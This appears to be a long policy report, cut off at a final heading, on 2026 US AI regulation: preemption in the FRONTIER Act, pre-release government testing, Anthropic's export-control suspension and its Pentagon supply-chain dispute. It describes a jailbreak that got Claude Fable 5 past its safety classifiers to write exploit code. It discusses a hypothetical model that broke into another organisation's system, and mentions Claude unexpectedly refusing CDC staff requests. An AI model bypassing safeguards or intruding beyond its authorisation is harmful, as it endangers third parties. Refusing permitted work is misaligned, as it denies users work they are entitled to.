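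Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI systems, their protections for children and their rules on what state governments buy. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it rests on general business and nuisance law. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since none of the three fields covers it.

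The clause is broader than it looks. The June draft would have lifted its ban after three years, but Section 9 has no end date. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. The ban on state incident reporting covers incidents "involving an AI model" of any size, while the federal duty to report applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the ban would stop a state from requiring incident reports from developers of smaller models that no federal rule covers. That gap could grow, because the bill lets officials raise the 10^26 threshold as technology changes but not lower it, and better algorithms tend to make smaller models more dangerous.

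In exchange, Congress would impose stricter duties than any of the three states does now. A developer would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework itself. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't do. The standard is loose, however. A company would pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects its models to cure diseases could justify a great deal of risk.

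The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No state has a comparable power over frontier models.

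### The example developer under the bill

California's emergency office thought the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, partly because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. It doesn't define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning includes a model entering another organisation's system without permission.

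The example developer would therefore have 72 hours to report its model's break-in to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This period would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe the incident had happened, which is earlier than in New York, where a company must first determine that it has. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report thirty days late could cost $30 million, less than seven hours of the company's turnover. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The bill's reporting rules would not require the developer to tell the organisation that its model broke into.

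For this incident, a federal ceiling would give the public more than current state laws do. The drawback would come later, if the federal definition missed a new kind of failure and states could not write their own definitions.

### The rewrite towards a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary that changes Section 9 to what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, which Lau and colleagues describe as AI systems helping to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. As of 29 November she had not released the text.

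| | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Laws on the development of AI models | Duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Only those weaker than the federal rules |
| End date | After three years | None | Unknown |
| Stricter state frontier laws | Overridden | Overridden | Left standing |
| Bill text public | Yes | Yes | No |

The missing text matters because a federal floor needs a way to decide which law is stricter. New York and the July bill both allow 72 hours to report, but New York starts the clock later. New York also has its own office that can write detailed rules, which a company might find more demanding than any deadline. If courts compare the laws one provision at a time, New York might lose its deadline but keep its office. If they compare whole statutes, either law could replace the other, depending on what a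 judge considers protective. The drafters could avoid much of this by letting every state rule stand unless a company cannot obey both it and the federal law, as Butler would.

### Rival bills and the votes

Several other proposals would restrict what companies may build more than the FRONTIER Act would. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to keep a working shutdown switch. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents'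 developers and operators, and Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead model testing.

These bills mainly address companies' duties and treat state law as secondary. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn has tied a broad national framework to preemption, and the bill text from her office includes a section titled "Preemption." Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November, so he will be able to vote on whether Congress overrides his law.

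The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless someone reintroduces it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and the president can veto what they pass. That makes a floor politically awkward, because many Republicans and companies wanted a federal law chiefly to end the state ones, and a floor would leave the strictest state laws in place. A ceiling would probably lose most Democrats.

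### One standard or fifty

The case for one standard is strongest for companies that sell the same product everywhere. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, points to laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it can use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he added, at a panel on 1 December, that states might define AI products differently and that the cost of keeping up falls hardest on small firms. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the FRONTIER Act, also prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte).

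CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. CCIA used its own assumptions for both, and a modest change in either would move the total by tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

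The estimate also covers state AI laws on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, so it offers little guidance on a clause that would displace a handful of safety laws for a few very large companies. According to the same analysis, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The patchwork argument is weak for the safety laws because all three states use nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and the small firms that Schruers worries about don't train models at that scale.

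Fiefia, the Utah Republican, defends the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try out different rules and show Congress which ones work. He points out that they acted because Congress hadn't, and he said of the three-year ban in the June draft that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The frontier laws partly support his argument. California wrote its statute first, Illinois added the compulsory audit, and the FRONTIER Act borrowed from both. If a federal law had frozen state rules in July 2025, Congress would have had much less to borrow.

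But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, and it would override the core of his Utah proposal. His position makes sense if the federal government regulates those catastrophic risks, but nobody on the panel was confident that it soon would. Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but was unsure how broad it would be.

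### What the developers asked for

The large developers started with different positions. In proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI and Google both wanted federal policy to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation with the government in return. Meta has complained that state laws are inconsistent and has spent money on state elections to resist them. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt in a June 2025 newspaper essay. He asked for a national transparency standard and accepted that such a standard could then replace state laws.

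By September 2026, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, a large shift from the voluntary bargain of eighteen months earlier. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in between. The new position also has the same commercial appeal as the company's August request for a tougher SB 53. A mandatory national rule can either let states set stricter rules or prevent them from doing so, and a developer that supports one may still want it to be the only rule it has to follow.

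## Government testing of models before release

While Congress debated a national rule, federal officials were already testing unreleased models with the developers' permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements since 2024, and by May 2026 both had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, but Meta is not among these five companies.

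### What the testers may see, publish and stop

Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release and can assess them again afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to customers. Developers often give it a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't learn whether a model is able to write an attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

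CAISI describes the purpose of the testing as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". It has no power to delay a launch, so a developer that disagrees with a finding can release the model anyway. Congress has not given the centre a permanent basis in law.

CAISI can publish its findings and sometimes has. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly reported on pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

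The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026 officials pushed out Collin Burns after four days in the job. The Washington Post reported that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre influence and money. Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right while the centre publishes nothing.

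UK AISI cannot stop a release either, but it publishes more. In April 2026, for example, it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Staff gave the model hacking exercises and simulated attacks on a company's network, and compared its results with those of earlier models. They found a clear advance but cautioned that a simulated network lacks the defenders and alarms of a well-protected real one. AISI described what the model could do and left the release decision to Anthropic.

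Even well-funded testers have trouble evaluating AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read the intermediate steps can miss a serious mistake, such as an agent breaking into someone else's system while correctly completing its assigned task.

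### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to a limited group of organisations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time an attacker needs. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws. A limited release gives defenders a head start, because a bank or a software maker can repair a flaw before the public has a tool that finds it. No rule gave the government a say in who belonged to the group.

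In early May, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models because of Mythos. Later that month, the White House had a text ready and invited leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump then called off the signing. The two explanations, his own worry about slowing innovation and pushback from industry, are compatible, since companies opposed to a review would have made much the same argument to him.

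Lennett calls the order that Trump signed on 2 June nearly identical to the abandoned draft. But the order cuts the government's early access from 90 days to 30, which is a large change for developers because a rival can release a competing model in two months.

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review. Officials first develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are above it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Four weeks earlier, CAISI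 had described itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government, but the order only requires officials to consult CAISI's parent department.

A developer can tell from its own records whether it has passed the EU's or California's threshold for training computation, but not whether it has passed a classified threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The secrecy has some justification, since a public test would show hostile states which attacks worry the government most, and a company could train a model to score just below the threshold. The classified threshold also doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI does test for.

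Under the voluntary framework that the order told officials to design, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. In effect, the order turned Anthropic's limited release into a general procedure and gave officials a part in it.

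Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or permits for new models. The clause does not ban licensing, though people often read it that way. Section 5 preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work.

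On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a restriction on giving sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

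The government therefore caused the suspension, although its order did not cover American customers. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The letter contained no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later worked out that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, had found the jailbreak. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

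Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. The company's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, and it says the Amazon technique only got through requests in that margin. When it gave the same problem to other models, all of them could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the controls took away an ability that Fable 5's users could already get from other models.

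Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the flaw small. The jailbreak was real, and the company trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government had grounds for caution, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and a broader jailbreak could have given a very large number of people access to that model's hacking ability. But the government could have handled a finding this narrow by privately requesting a fix. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

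Cooperating with government testers had not protected Anthropic. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that sent the letter, later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which made their judgement public.

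On the day the controls ended, Anthropic expanded its commitments to the government. It promised officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work with the evaluators, provide computing power for tests, and warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Fortune's Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce", reached while the company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use.

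Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. Such a scale would also give officials a stated basis for acting, though companies would be writing the standard that the government applied to them.

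### The August framework and who used it

After officials met the August deadline for the framework, one of them said the White House would discuss it with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had not published the text and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Days earlier, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether taking part was really voluntary were still unclear.

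The text was still secret in September. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the White House to release it, and Tim Harper, who works there, said the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law. A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted it published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview had largely left out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. It is hard for small developers to prepare for a review when only their largest competitors have read the rules.

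There is no official list of participants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a review took place. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he told Axios taking part was not mandatory, "But we of course did it". He called the process productive, but his remarks do not show what the officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

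Anthropic limited its next model of this type, Claude Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. This looks like the joint choice of partners described in the June order, but Anthropic did not mention the framework in its statement.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had also asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek site Enikos. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the administration wants to secure American systems before its partners see the models. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and said that his staff had tested Astra before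 its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

This is a serious problem for Britain, which has made the institute's early access to models central to its AI policy. The companies it relies on are based in another country, whose government can ask them to delay that access. The delay may also leave British hospitals and banks less time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

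### Is a voluntary review a licence?

China in practice requires the kind of government approval before release that the June order disclaims. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the company cannot launch the service until officials accept the filing. The assessment covers political content, discrimination and privacy, among other things, and the regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered. A Chinese company therefore knows that it needs approval and can see who has received it, but it has little chance of contesting a refusal. The measures exempt research that isn't offered to the public, so they don't cover models still in the laboratory.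 Developers read the EU Act as having the same limit.

In the United States, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. On this view, a developer can decline the review, leave it halfway, or release a model that worried officials, all without penalty under the order. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose review overran the 30 days would have no claim under it.

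The subtitle of the Ropes & Gray briefing gives the other view, calling the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications". Frontier developers depend on the federal government for contracts and for permission to serve customers abroad, and the Fable 5 suspension showed how quickly officials can withdraw that permission. Another law firm briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Altman's "of course" suggests that OpenAI did not seriously consider refusing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, which is how they would plan for a required permit.

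For the largest American developers, the second view is closer to the truth, though the Fable 5 case only partly supports it. The case shows that the government can stop a model even after its developer has cooperated for months, as Anthropic had, so it is not evidence that refusing a review leads to export controls. A licence usually gives a company some security, because the authority has reviewed the product and needs a reason to change its mind. These developers carry much of the burden of a licence but get little of that security.

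The review works on companies that run their models on their own computers and want to keep the government's goodwill, but it may have no force over others. A Chinese laboratory has no reason to submit its models to the NSA. An American company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so an export control imposed three days after release would come too late.

A large developer would test this judgement by openly refusing a review without consequences, or by releasing a model after officials objected. Neither is publicly known to have happened, though the second could have happened in secret because nobody has to disclose reviews.

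Some legislators want to replace the ambiguity with a legal duty. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline. The bill would in effect create a licence, and it would give companies the deadline that the June order doesn't enforce.

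Anthropic might accept something similar. In its statement of 12 June, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. It complained that the Commerce Department had blocked a release without such a process.

### The example developer under review

The hacking ability of the example developer's model determines whether it is covered, regardless of the 3×10^26 operations used to train it. Breaking into another organisation's system is strong evidence of that ability. The developer can ask the NSA for a decision while the model is still under development.

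Suppose the answer is yes, and the company wants to give the model to its first outside partners on 1 March 2027. It would offer the government access from 30 January, 30 days earlier. Under the May draft's 90-day period, access would have begun on 1 December 2026. The company can run its own tests during the same period, so a well-planned review need not delay the release. But the company would have to agree with officials on who the first partners are, and its European customers might have to wait.

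The June order does not require the company to report the break-in, though the secret framework may contain such a request. If officials learn of it during the review, the confidentiality terms that protect the developer could prevent them from telling the organisation whose system the model entered. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and a developer whose model escaped from a test did not intend the access.

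If the company refuses the review, it owes nothing, but it risks an order like the one Anthropic received. The company's revenue is about $110 million a day, so if this model brought in a third of that, an 18-day shutdown would put about $660 million of sales at risk. The loss would be smaller because some customers would switch to its older models, but it would still probably be far more than the $3 million that a first violation could cost the company in California, New York and Illinois combined.

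## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The federal government also buys the models it tests, and as a buyer it can ask for terms that aren't in any statute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with the company, and by March 2026 it had declared Anthropic a danger to national security. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the events in between. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

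### How the talks broke down

The department used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These two limits caused no trouble for a long time, and while they were in force the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

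In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

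Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appears to. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was about who had the final say, since the limits would have changed little in practice if both sides meant what they said.

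A military operation overseas worsened the dispute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of Claude in the operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with another contractor. The record doesn't show what the executive asked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

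On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a hazard and the second that it is indispensable. Hegseth also told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. That same day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but it did not give way on military use.

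At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to comply. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had set out the reasons for them in a memo, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never concluded it.

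### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two laws at once. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because it worried that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law covers what "any person" may do to a product, and that its list of actions ends with "or otherwise manipulate".

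Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. A company that objects to a FASCSA decision goes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic sued in an ordinary district court in San Francisco, where it is based. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

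The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping courts out of wartime procurement.

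### Judge Lin's ruling, claim by claim

Lin decided her case on 27 August without a trial. Anthropic won four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

The most important issue was free speech. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for speaking on a matter of public concern. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Much of the proof came from officials' words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. But its lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models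 whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have spared the company, so its refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation.

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause usually requires the government to give notice and hear a reply before it takes away something like the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. A reply could have changed the outcome, because the main concern in the memo was that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers stopped defending the concern about interference during operations.

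The third successful claim was that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban all commerce with Anthropic. Lin held that the designation did not apply because openly refusing a contract term is not covert sabotage by an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped safeguards set by Congress and his own department. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

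Anthropic also won its claim that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had no legal authority to carry out Trump's order. The ruling on this claim did not cover five more agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because it was not clear that they had made a final decision. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, which Lin thought the company had barely argued.

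The court went on to issue a permanent injunction. It doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Anthropic had never asked for that.

### The appeals court's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority's reasoning starts with the word "manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude in the ordinary sense of the word, because it deliberately shapes how the product works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth could therefore exclude the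 company without finding any malice.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm briefing critical of the ruling, covers the rest of the majority's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply changed versions later. It excused the lack of advance notice because the Iran war began within days of the dispute and Anthropic could reply afterwards. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, concluding that Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed.

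Henderson thought that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary says she thought it did, which must be a mistake, because that was the majority's position. She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The text partly supports the majority, because Congress wrote "any person" and people manipulate things for good reasons as well as bad ones. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On the majority's reading, a secretary could therefore designate almost any of Anthropic's competitors too, if he also found the step necessary and no milder one available. Frazier (2026),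 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

The ruling also blurs the distinction between Claude's training and the contract terms. Lin found that the two disputed limits exist only in the contract, and that Anthropic can neither enforce them technically nor see how the department uses Claude. Claude's training to refuse some requests is separate, and the department had tolerated it since 2024.

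### Where the two rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | Speech did not cause the designation |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Urgency excused the lack of it |
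| Result | Designation void | Designation in force |

The rulings are compatible on motive because the two statutes are worded differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result. No judge in either case found that Anthropic had tried to sabotage anything.

The two courts really do disagree about speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, after the same failed talks and angry posts. It is hard to see how Anthropic's public criticism could be a main reason for one determination and irrelevant to the other.

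The D.C. Circuit had held only five weeks earlier that the government should have warned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision. The majority distinguished Anthropic's case, saying that war made it urgent. That distinction is legitimate, but the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says the department used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

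### A buyer's control and a supplier's conscience

A military has to know that the equipment it plans operations around will work. A supplier's terms would bind soldiers in situations the supplier never foresaw, and its executives answer to shareholders, while the secretary of war answers to an elected president. If one company can exclude a lawful use, other suppliers can too. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit, which no commander could accept in a battle. A smaller problem of this kind occurred in 2025, when Claude unexpectedly refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model, until Anthropic fixed the problem. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-restricted models could cause military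 operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's best reply is that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. A designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it also affects the company's dealings with other firms. If the government can impose one on a supplier for its terms and public statements, every contractor negotiates under that threat, and the people who best understand a technology's dangers have a reason to keep quiet about them. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

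The government's argument justifies ending the contract. It may also justify keeping Claude out of weapons that other contractors build, since cancelling the government's own agreement with Anthropic wouldn't do that. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can already exclude a subcontractor, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo. The argument does not support Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, which his lawyers declined to defend. The government also did not act as if it feared sabotage. By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

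### What other developers agreed to

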